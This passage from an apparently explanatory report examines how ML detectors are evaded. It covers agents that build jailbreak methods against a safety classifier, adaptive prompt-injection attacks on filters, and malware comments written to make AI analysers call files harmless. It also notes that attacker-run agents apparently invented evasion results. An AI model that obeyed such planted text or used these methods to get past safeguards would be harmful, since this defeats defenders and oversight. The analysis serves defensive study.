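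In the first version of the study, from March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and the best agent on the real defences broke 21%. In the version Carlini and colleagues published that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and a group of agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from untidy research code, which gives a defender little lasting security. These scores are from mid-2025, so they are best treated as a lower limit for newer systems.

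*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent general methods of attack. Each agent started with more than 30 existing methods and their results, then repeatedly wrote a new one, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model OpenAI released to judge whether messages break a given policy. The researchers tested the finished methods on 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen. The best new method got 32 of them past the safeguard, compared with 19 for the best existing method.

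The agents also developed methods on small, unrelated models. One of these methods succeeded every time against MetaSecAlign, while the best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. The system ran by itself, though a person could step in if an agent got stuck or found a way to cheat the scoring. These were white-box attacks, so the results don't measure how many queries a remote attacker would need. But anyone can download GPT-OSS-Safeguard and attack a private copy. The owner of a service that uses it would see nothing until the finished attack arrived.

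Automated attacks have also improved in the black-box setting. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded at a significant rate against most of the prompt-injection defences that had stopped a fixed attack. It generally did better against defences that used a learned component at run time, such as a language model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task.

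### What retries add up to

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li set AI attackers against AI defenders in 21 scenarios. When they counted only the attacker's first message, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded, but that rate applies only to attackers who give up after one attempt.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

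1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Chance per try | Tries for a 50% chance of success | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If a defender cuts the chance that each try succeeds by a factor of ten, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries. This helps a lot if each try takes a person an hour, but very little if a program can make thousands overnight. If a detector misses 1% of tries, the defender has to stop the attacker after five to keep the overall chance of success below 5%.

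In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions against PromptGuard succeeded, depending on the assistant behind the filter. At the higher rate, about a dozen independent tries would give a 95% chance of success. These figures may overstate an attacker's chances, because the competition rewarded the shortest working attack and entrants often resubmitted trimmed versions of attacks that had already worked.

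Real tries are not independent, and this can help either side. Resending a blocked file won't beat a detector that always gives the same file the same verdict. Suppose 95% of an attacker's possible files never get through in any version, and each new version of a file in the other 5% has a 20% chance of getting through. The average chance per try is still 1%, but an attacker stuck with one randomly chosen file has only a 5% chance of success, even after 300 tries. An attacker who can switch files does much better, because they will soon find one of the 5%.

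The search attack showed some of this dependence. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries, and Nasr and colleagues thought several fresh starts would have worked better than one long run. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed in fewer tries than the formula predicts, because later tries are better than the first.

### Hiding, limiting and blurring the answers

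Hiding a detector's score gives attackers less to learn from, but does little on its own to stop them. It is easy to do, and most services probably do it already. In the tests with stricter thresholds, EvadeHC did better with only yes-or-no answers than an earlier attack that could see the scores. At PDFrate's strictest setting, EvadeHC succeeded on 35% of files, while the earlier attack's success rate fell as low as 26%. Dang and colleagues suggest this is because EvadeHC also learned from checking whether each file still worked, and because the score of a detector that can be fooled is not a very reliable guide.

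Keeping the design secret helped a little in one case. MELON runs the assistant a second time on a task the attacker isn't supposed to know about, and compares the two runs. On one model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence existed, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Limits on queries should do more, because they cap *n* directly. A limit of 100 queries per attacker would have stopped most of the EvadeHC runs, which needed several hundred, but not the typical successful attack on the prompt filters, which needed between 21 and 46. A limit works best with a stricter threshold. PDFrate's threshold of 0.35 protected most files only because the attacker had to stop at 2,500 queries, and a longer search might have found more evasions.

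In practice a service applies its limits to each account, and one attacker can have many accounts. If the service bans an account after 20 suspicious submissions, an attacker who needs 494 queries has to open 25 accounts, and one who needs 46 has to open three. The ban's effect depends on how much an account costs. A bank account that requires an identity check is expensive to replace, but a free email address is not. Dang and colleagues assumed that an email provider would eventually block the attacker, but neither they nor Nasr and colleagues tested the effect of bans.

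Neither limits nor bans help when the attacker can run the detector privately, as with any filter its maker has released for download and antivirus software that works offline. The attacker can then make as many tries as they like and send only the one that works.

A defender could also randomise some verdicts. Dang and colleagues suggest sometimes reversing the answer for files whose scores are close to the threshold, which would confuse the attacker's search without affecting most ordinary files. They didn't test this, and it may not be enough. An attacker can submit the same file several times and take the majority answer. If the detector reverses one answer in ten at random, five submissions per file reduce the error to about 0.9%, so the defence does little more than multiply the attacker's queries by five. Reversing answers also lets through some files that the detector would have flagged,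 so an attacker with a file near the threshold could keep sending it until it got through.

The defender can prevent this by using a secret key to choose which answers to reverse, so that the same file always gets the same answer. The attacker would then have to alter the file slightly each time.

Dang and colleagues also say their results defeat an older proposal to choose at random among several models that use different features. This claim goes beyond what they tested, because both detectors they attacked always gave the same answer to the same file.

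### Remembering earlier queries

The replies so far treat each query separately, but the queries in a search can be linked. EvadeHC submits hundreds of variants of the same malicious PDF, and Dang and colleagues suggest that a detector could remember past submissions and look for groups of similar ones. Nelson and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their own method, which starts from the input the attacker wants to send, so its queries reveal the attacker's goal.

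Chen, Carlini and Wagner developed a defence of this kind in 2020, and other researchers have since published attacks designed to get round it. The defenders in the study by Jain and colleagues treated each message as a new conversation, so the study can't show how much remembering earlier messages would have helped.

Looking for signs of a search has an advantage over building a better detector, because the defender doesn't have to recognise the harmful input. If a search needs 500 queries to succeed, a defender who notices it after 50 can block the account in time, whichever blind spot the search would have found.

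A defence that remembers past queries also has to decide which ones count as similar, and attackers can exploit that decision. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used kept a varied collection of candidates and tried different languages, formats and disguises, so its queries would probably be harder to group than hundreds of versions of one PDF. An attacker can also divide the search between several accounts. The defence then has to compare queries across all accounts, which makes accidental matches more likely.

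Harmless users send similar inputs too. A software company may submit twenty builds of the same program in a week, and a business may email thousands of nearly identical invoices. A defence that stores past queries and flags similar ones will therefore produce false positives of its own, and an adaptive attacker can try to stay below its threshold.

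## What do detectors in everyday use miss?

Detectors in everyday use have blind spots, and some are easy to exploit. In 2019 researchers got most of the malware they tried past a commercial antivirus product by adding text from a video game to it. In a 2026 test, two commercial detectors of machine-written text missed at least 96% of it after a rewriting tool had processed it once. But nobody knows what share of all attacks deployed detectors miss, because unnoticed attacks don't get recorded.

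### Why the records understate misses

Suppose 1,000 malicious files reach a company, its detector flags 900, and someone later discovers 20 of the 100 that got through. The company's records now show 20 misses among 920 malicious files, a miss rate of about 2%, when the true rate is 10%. The error is worst for blind spots. If the detector passes a whole class of malicious files, and no person or other product recognises them either, the records show no misses in that class.

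Every source of evidence about missed attacks has gaps or limits. A product's own log contains only the attacks it recognised. Reports from users add some of the others. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. These emails came to light because recipients reported them, so the most convincing ones are probably absent. Rescanning old files with updated products reveals only the misses that the industry has since corrected. A laboratory test with known labels counts every miss, but on inputs that the researchers chose. Researchers who defeat a product in a demonstration prove that it has a blind spot, but not that criminals exploit it.

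### An antivirus model that trusted a game

Cylance PROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, published a way to bypass it. They had found that the product relied heavily on the readable text in a file and strongly favoured one game. SC Media attributed this bias to Cylance's programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Skylight added text from the game to the end of malicious files, which improved their scores enough for most of them to pass. The malware still worked because the added text never ran.

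TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that, in Skylight's tests, the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, an American group that publishes warnings about software flaws. Even at 50%, an attacker with a handful of malicious files could expect several to get past the detector, and adding the text takes no skill.

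The detector treated the game's text as a sign of harmlessness, much as the linear detector described earlier treated features with negative weights, and anyone could copy that text. A monotonic detector would have resisted the added text, but it could not have learned from the text that the game was harmless.

Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. Cylance released a fix three days later. The fix added checks for tampering with a file's features, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance then said the flaw was fully fixed.

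The CERT Coordination Center was less confident. It expected the fix to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgement on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, not on tests of the repaired product. It also knew of no public evidence on whether file structure restricts attackers more than image structure does. The case shows that a deployed detector had a blind spot that was easy to exploit, but not whether the fix closed it or shifted it to other features.

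### Files that every scanner first passed

VirusTotal scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used it to collect more than 3.2 million files first uploaded between September 2023 and December 2024. They included a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product had flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned these files again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one.

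Joyce and colleagues trained boosted trees and tested them on ordinary malware and on the challenge set. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen harmless file scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one, which is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. Each row below the first is for a separate model trained on one type of file.

| Type of file | Ordinary malware | Malware that every product first missed |
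|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Windows, .NET | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Android | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Linux | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| PDF | 0.9% | 9.3% |

Across all types, the new models miss malware about fifteen times as often on the challenge set. The products that had missed these files did not include the new models, so the products and the models seem to miss some of the same malware.

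Joyce and colleagues preferred another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are real malware as the threshold changes. It fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on the challenge set. Much of that fall could come from the mix of files, because half of the files in the ordinary set were malicious, compared with about 2% in the challenge set. The Android and PDF models show how much the mix matters. Their errors in the right-hand column of the table are nearly the same, but the Android model's precision-recall score is 0.24, with about 1% of its test files malicious, while the PDF model's is 0.78, with 12% malicious.

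Novelty doesn't fully explain why the challenge files are hard to detect. Joyce and colleagues also tested the model on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. The precision-recall score was 0.899, even though less than 1% of the files in that test were malicious. That mix was even less favourable than the one in the challenge test. The model therefore did better on unfamiliar families than on files that every product had initially missed.

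The challenge set can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because Joyce and colleagues kept as many challenge files as they could find but sampled the rest of the malware to fixed weekly quotas. The set also leaves out the most successful malware, because the dataset labels a file harmless if no product flagged it on the later scan either. A model that correctly flags such a file is marked as raising a false alarm, and a model trained on the dataset learns to treat similar files as harmless.

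### Drift over weeks and years

*EMBER2024* also tests for drift, because its files are ordered by date. Joyce and colleagues trained their model on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.5% of the malware. They concluded that it resists several weeks of drift, mostly by recognising new versions of familiar families.

This is good news for a company that updates its detector every few months. But 12 weeks is short, and the result is an average over that period, so it doesn't show whether the model was getting worse by the end. Ponte and colleagues found that, over five years, most deep neural networks did well only right after deployment. Both results are consistent with a detector that gets worse slowly while malware authors revise existing programs, and faster when new families replace them.

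### Malware with text for AI analysts

Some security companies now give the text extracted from a suspicious file to a language model and ask whether the file is malicious. Malware authors have responded by adding text addressed to these models. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced such text through 84 malware samples in four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman works for Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco.

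The first family is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment falsely telling AI tools that the script is harmless and only does arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a different kind of comment, meant to make the model refuse to analyse the file. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) mentions more elaborate text written to trick particular language models.

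The best of these techniques shifted the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. Cadieux's summary gives this figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman gives it only for the best ones, so the usual rate is presumably lower. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) found that an earlier attempt of this kind failed against some models.

A language model that the text deceives 35% of the time is a poor detector by itself, but few of these files would be checked only by a language model. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) says of one such file that ordinary rules and checks on a program's behaviour still work, and that the companies at risk are those that let a language model sort files first. Cadieux points out that one of Talos's four families tries to disable the computer's security software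 as well as using the text.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this text, because it has to be readable. A person who looks at the file can detect it, but an automated search has to recognise wording that the attacker is free to change. Nasr and colleagues showed that an adaptive attacker easily gets past filters for this kind of text. Talos found its 84 samples by searching for such language, so they don't include any text that the search failed to recognise. Fetterman's stronger recommendation is to build the system so that the model treats everything in a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

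### Machine-written text before and after rewriting

Detectors of machine-written text are easier to study, because researchers can produce the text themselves and know who or what wrote it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 came from 2013–15, before chatbots, and 336 from 2023–25.

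Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each abstract. It edited the abstract alone, edited it with the article for context, and wrote a new one from the article. The researchers then put every version through a "humaniser", a commercial tool that rewrites text to get it past detectors. Both detectors flagged any text that scored 0.5 or higher.

| | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
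|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstracts flagged | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| New AI abstracts missed | 2.6% | 15.7% | 2.7% | 14.9% |
| AI edits of the abstract alone missed | 35.6% | 62.4% | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| All three AI versions missed | 19.4% | 44.2% | 13.5% | 38.4% |
| All three missed after the humaniser | 98.5% | 96.0% | 96.6% | 96.1% |

Pangram was good at recognising abstracts that a model had written from scratch, until the humaniser rewrote them. The humaniser got no feedback from either detector during the test, so the person using it didn't have to search for a version that would pass. Lowering the threshold probably wouldn't have helped much, since Pangram's average score for the humanised versions of the recent abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04. But Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some that passed the detectors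 may have been useless.

Whether the edited abstracts count as misses depends on a university's rules. Karr and colleagues treat them as a stand-in for permitted help with language, and conclude that honest students who edit with AI are more likely to be flagged than cheats who use a humaniser. The flag rates support that comparison, but Gemini was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

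The zeros in the first row are encouraging, but with only 306 abstracts the true false-positive rate could still be around 1%. The higher rates for recent abstracts are harder to interpret because some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues link this difference to style, because texts with more long and academic words scored higher. But style alone is a weak explanation, because neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–15. Wider use of AI in those fields would fit the figures just as well. Some other detectors do far worse on human writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared several on academic texts from 2018–22 and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%.

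Karr and colleagues also measured agreement between Pangram and GPTZero using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa fell from about 0.5 before the humaniser was applied to about 0.2 afterwards. The detectors must still have given the same verdict on at least 92% of the humanised AI versions, nearly always a pass, because each passed at least 96% of them. Kappa was low because they seldom flagged the same texts.

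Karr and colleagues advise universities to look at drafts and revision histories before punishing anyone. Students can now fake those too. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, describes "autotypers" that enter a finished essay into a document over several hours, adding typing errors and corrections.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that research on evasion had drifted away from what attackers do. Many published attacks depend on gradients, which an attacker can use to work out how the detector's score would respond to a small change in each feature. The researchers, who examined 100 evasive phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 contest in getting past phishing detectors, said that real attackers use simple tactics instead. One of them, Hyrum Anderson, had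 said in 2017 that all models have blind spots. The two positions are compatible, because attackers don't need gradients if blind spots are easy to find.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network break-ins, points out that outsiders can't send test queries to a deployed model, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It also repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

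The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attackers rarely compute gradients on a private copy of a detector, because the finished file need not show that they did. A better argument is that an attacker who can copy a comment from someone else's script, or pay for a humaniser, has little reason to do anything harder.

Recorded attacks that look simple may depend on difficult work that somebody did once. Ashkenazy and Zini needed skill and patience to work out what made Cylance's model classify a file as safe, but once they had, anyone could have used the result.

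### Whether AI agents have changed this

The experiments in *Claudini* suggest that capable AI agents could do that difficult work, so as of 2026 the argument from cost needs reconsidering. Security companies' records show little sign of a change, but they are weak evidence that none has occurred. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, whose product raised alerts for all 12. Unit 42 concludes that AI affects how malware authors write their code but doesn't help it evade detection.

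That conclusion is too strong for the data. Unit 42 searched for exact copies of already identified files, so it would have missed a new version written by AI. Its records from customers' computers end in June 2025 and do not cover more recent agents. The collection also included ordinary malware that just had an AI product's name in its filename. Sophos, another security company, reviewed 86 customer cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had marked as involving AI, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them.

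Sophos investigated a case closer to what Apruzzese and colleagues thought attackers didn't bother with. *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attacker, linked to a ransomware group, who set up separate computers running Sophos and CrowdStrike security products. AI agents coordinated by Claude Opus 4.5 read published security research, picked out evasion techniques, tested them on these computers and reported the results. The attacker's software had nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 techniques.

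The agents' documents recorded rising success, but the test data Sophos examined didn't support this, and Sophos suspects the models invented some of the results. Sophos discovered the project because its files set off alerts on a customer's network. A similar laboratory whose files raised no alerts would be much harder to find, so the failure of this one partly reflects how it was discovered.

Even this attacker seems to have started from known techniques, so in that sense most known evasion is still simple. But the agents made it easier to try many techniques on private copies of the products. The claim that outsiders can't test their attacks on a deployed detector is reasonable for a company's internal network monitor, but false for security software that anyone can buy. For that software, the number of attempts an attacker can make now depends mainly on computing costs, and it may be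 worth using an agent to look for blind spots that were once too tedious to search for.

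## Do several detectors cover each other's blind spots?

Several detectors can cover each other's blind spots if they miss different inputs. In practice they often miss the same ones, and an adaptive attacker can look for inputs that get past all of them. In most published tests, combining detectors made evasion somewhat harder but didn't prevent it. Adding a detector helps most when it examines evidence that the attacker's changes don't affect.

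### What independence is worth

Suppose two malware detectors each miss 10% of malicious files and flag 1% of harmless ones, and a company blocks any file that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss only 10% × 10% = 1% of malicious files. If they miss exactly the same files, the pair still misses 10%. In general, two detectors with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ both miss a share

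*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

of malicious files, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In this example the share is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

The second detector also adds false alarms. With 999,000 harmless files a day, one detector raises 9,990 false alarms, and two whose false alarms are independent raise 19,880. The company could raise both thresholds to get back to 9,990, but each detector would then miss more malware. A pair should therefore be compared with a single detector whose threshold has been lowered until it raises as many false alarms as the pair.

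Detectors' errors are hard to make independent because some files are difficult for every detector. Suppose 90% of malicious files are easy and 10% are hard, and each of two detectors misses 2% of the easy files and 82% of the hard ones. Each detector misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, both miss 6.8% of the files, nearly seven times the 1% expected if their errors were fully independent. The malware that every product on VirusTotal initially missed was hard in this way, since the new models Joyce and colleagues trained also did worse on it.

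Software engineers have met the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's well-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Five AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program, and many of the failures coincided. In another study the paper describes, a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. These were ordinary programs, but detectors trained on the same public datasets may well have as much in common.

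*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that researchers who combine safeguards for language models haven't measured how much the safeguards' errors differ. Measuring this on a fixed set of attacks would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can concentrate on whatever all the detectors miss.

### A second model to catch attacks on the first

Researchers have tested adding a second model most thoroughly on image classifiers, where the second model is meant to recognise pictures altered to fool the first.

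In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small neural network, the detector, to a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. The detector learned to use the classifier's internal activity to tell ordinary photographs from altered ones. They tested it on equal numbers of each, so guessing would have been right half the time. For every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, the detector was right more than 80% of the time. This was impressive because people could see no difference between the two sets of photographs.

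The attacks in that test were not designed to fool the detector. Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector and altered each photograph to fool both at once. At some settings, the detector did little better than guessing, and the classifier classified fewer than 30% of the photographs correctly. Retraining the detector against this attacker brought its accuracy back above 70%.

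Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then examined ten detection methods from seven papers and beat them all. Some failed even against an attacker who didn't know that a detector was there. The detector that Metzen and colleagues had designed caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger one, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of ordinary photographs. An attacker who knew about the detector could always get past it by changing the photograph about a third more than an unprotected classifier required, which was still too little for a person to notice. (Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the basic detector, not the version retrained against informed attackers.)

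Methods that used a second neural network were the least effective of the ten. The most effective ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and checked whether its answers agreed. To evade it, an attacker had to change photographs about five times as much, though the changes remained invisible. Another method seemed to work on handwritten digits, but only because the attacks had put faint marks in the borders of the images, which are almost always black. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the borders unchanged.

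### Three detectors at once

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak detectors might be strong together. They combined three that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected a photograph if any of the three flagged it. If *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ are the detectors' scores, and each flags scores above zero, the combination flags a photograph when

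*D*(*x*) = max(*D*₁(*x*), *D*₂(*x*), *D*₃(*x*)) > 0.

The combination is thus a single detector with a more complicated score, and an attacker who knows all three detectors can attack *D* directly, as He and colleagues did successfully. The average change they needed rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, and was still invisible.

They also made attacks against one detector at a time and checked whether these fooled the other two.

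| Attack made against the detector of | Fools pixel detector | Fools middle-layer detector | Fools final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| The classifier's middle layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| The classifier's final hidden layer | 21% | 18% | 100% |

This overlap can't be the whole reason the combination was weak, although He and colleagues thought it was the explanation. Almost every attack fooled the final-layer detector, but Carlini and Wagner had found that detector useless on these photographs anyway. Attacks made against it fooled each of the others only about a fifth of the time. An attacker who aimed at all three at once still succeeded, so a low rate of accidental overlap doesn't mean shared blind spots are hard to find. Nasr and colleagues saw something similar with prompts, where the search attack usually got past both a filter and the assistant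 behind it.

*ATHENA* (2020) makes a more optimistic case for combining weak defences. It trains many classifiers, each on images transformed in a different way, and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. It accepts that two or three transformations are unlikely to stop every attack, but argues that a larger and more varied set can. However, having many classifiers is not enough on its own. One of the other systems that He and colleagues defeated had 21, each trained to recognise a different set of digits. The attacker still got all the relevant ones to agree on the same wrong answer. This took 81% more change to the image than a single classifier required, which is a real increase but a small one for 21 models.

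### Why detecting tampering is nearly as hard as resisting it

Many researchers had assumed that noticing an altered image must be easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the gap is smaller than it looks. Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original input correctly and, after any change of size up to ε, either still labels it correctly or rejects it. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

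1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector accepts it, give the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search every input within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and give that input's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph of a cat by ε/2. The detector accepts the original photograph, which is within ε/2 of the altered one, so the search in step 2 is sure to find something. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector never gives a wrong label that close to the original, so the answer must be "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

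The search makes this classifier far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move by up to four units in either direction, there are about 9^3,072 photographs to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The classifier still gives a way to judge claims about detectors. One paper reported a detector that was robust for 75% of photographs at a distance of 2.9. If that were true, the slow classifier would be robust for 75% at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier was robust for 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Most of those claims came from tests on fixed attacks, so they were probably wrong.

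This argument has a gap, because a classifier with unlimited computing time might be much more robust than a practical one. Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks where this is true. Tramèr replies that a shortage of training data, not computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers of real images. Certified detectors and classifiers, whose robustness is proved, also fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier he considered was robust for 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector was robust for 37% at twice that distance.

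A factor of two in distance is useful, but a defender who can't build a robust malware detector shouldn't expect to solve the problem by adding a second model that looks for signs of evasion. The theorem applies only when distance is measured the same way in both directions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can add things to a file but not remove them, which is the case that monotonic detectors handle.

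### Attacks that carry over

An attack "transfers" if it was made against one model and also fools another. Transfer lets an attacker develop an attack on a private substitute without querying the real detector. It also shows how much two models have in common.

Detectors trained on different examples can still share blind spots. Carlini and Wagner split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained a detector of Metzen and colleagues' design on each half. Attacks made against the first detector fooled the second 84% of the time, and 98% when the attacker made somewhat larger changes. The halves had no images in common, but they came from the same source and contained the same patterns.

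Adversarial training can make attacks transfer more easily between models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained image classifiers with 36 designs and compared them with ordinary versions. Testing every pair would have taken too long, so they made attacks against four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using both versions of each. The table shows how many of 2,000 attacked photographs the larger models still classified correctly.

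| Attack made against | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13% | 27% |
| Ordinary models | 48% | 33% |

An adversarially trained model was fairly resistant to attacks made against ordinary models, but very vulnerable to attacks made against other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues think this is because adversarial training pushes models towards the same features. In a photograph of an ostrich, the ordinary version of one design relied most on the texture of the feathers and the background, while the adversarially trained version relied most on the head, body and legs. An attack that disrupts those features will probably fool any other model that uses them.

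The attacks in this experiment could change each pixel by 16 units, but the models had trained against changes of only two, so the results don't show that adversarial training fails against the changes it was designed for. They do suggest that two hardened detectors may protect each other less than their separate test results imply. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a comparison of many language models whose errors became more alike as the models became more capable, which is a concern for anyone who uses one language model to check another.

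### A malware detector with three layers

Commercial antivirus products usually combine different kinds of detector, but their makers keep the details secret. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open version with three layers:

- **Signatures:** 236 handwritten rules that look for known sequences of bytes, and a list of trusted Windows files.
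- **A static model:** boosted trees that score a file without running it.
- **A behaviour model:** a neural network that reads a report of what the program does when an emulator runs it.

In the standard design, a file that isn't on the trusted list must get past all three detectors. The researchers took 700 malicious files and disguised them by adding material, some of it from harmless programs. They considered four types of attacker: those who knew nothing about the system, those who knew only the signatures, those who knew only the static model, and those who knew both.

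The fixed signature rules stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Some of the borrowed material itself matched a rule, and an attacker who knew the rules could choose other material. The rules and the static model therefore covered each other's blind spots quite well, but much of that protection depended on the attacker not knowing the rules. Ponte and colleagues think an attacker could realistically extract them, because antivirus products often store them on the user's computer.

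The behaviour model added little protection against these attacks, although it should have been the best defence because padding doesn't change what a program does. It was less accurate than the static model to begin with, and a second detector helps only if it catches files that the first one misses.

The way the layers were connected also affected how well the system resisted attack. Running a program in the emulator takes about eight seconds, so some versions of the system let the static model pass any file it scored as almost certainly harmless. The fastest of these still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. But an attacker who fooled the static model that thoroughly got past the whole system, because the file never reached the emulator. To save more time, the researchers had trained this version's behaviour model on only the 3,373 reports for files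 the static model was unsure about, instead of all 67,611, and this version stopped almost nothing under attack. The standard design was the most robust against nearly every attacker, but took more than four seconds per file on average.

These results probably overstate the system's security. Ponte and colleagues found no usable tools for attacking the behaviour model, and searching for files that beat all three layers together would have taken too long. They instead attacked the first two layers, or substitutes for them, and tested the resulting files on the whole system. An attacker with more time could do at least as well.

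### A verifier trained against the attacker

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, returned to the idea of a second network that checks an image classifier. Their verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, then trains on images altered to fool both. When the classifier gives a label, the system rejects the image if the verifier considers that label unlikely. During training, the attacks also imitate "activation signatures", the patterns of internal activity that ordinary images of each class produce. (They have nothing to do with malware signatures.)

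The attacker in the tests knew both networks. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of ordinary images, between 51% and 57% of successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, compared with 97–100% for four simpler detectors. The verifier had trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When the attacks instead limited the total change to the image, the results were much less consistent:

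| Images | Limit on each pixel | Limit on total change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 57% got past | 96% got past |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 57% | 95% |
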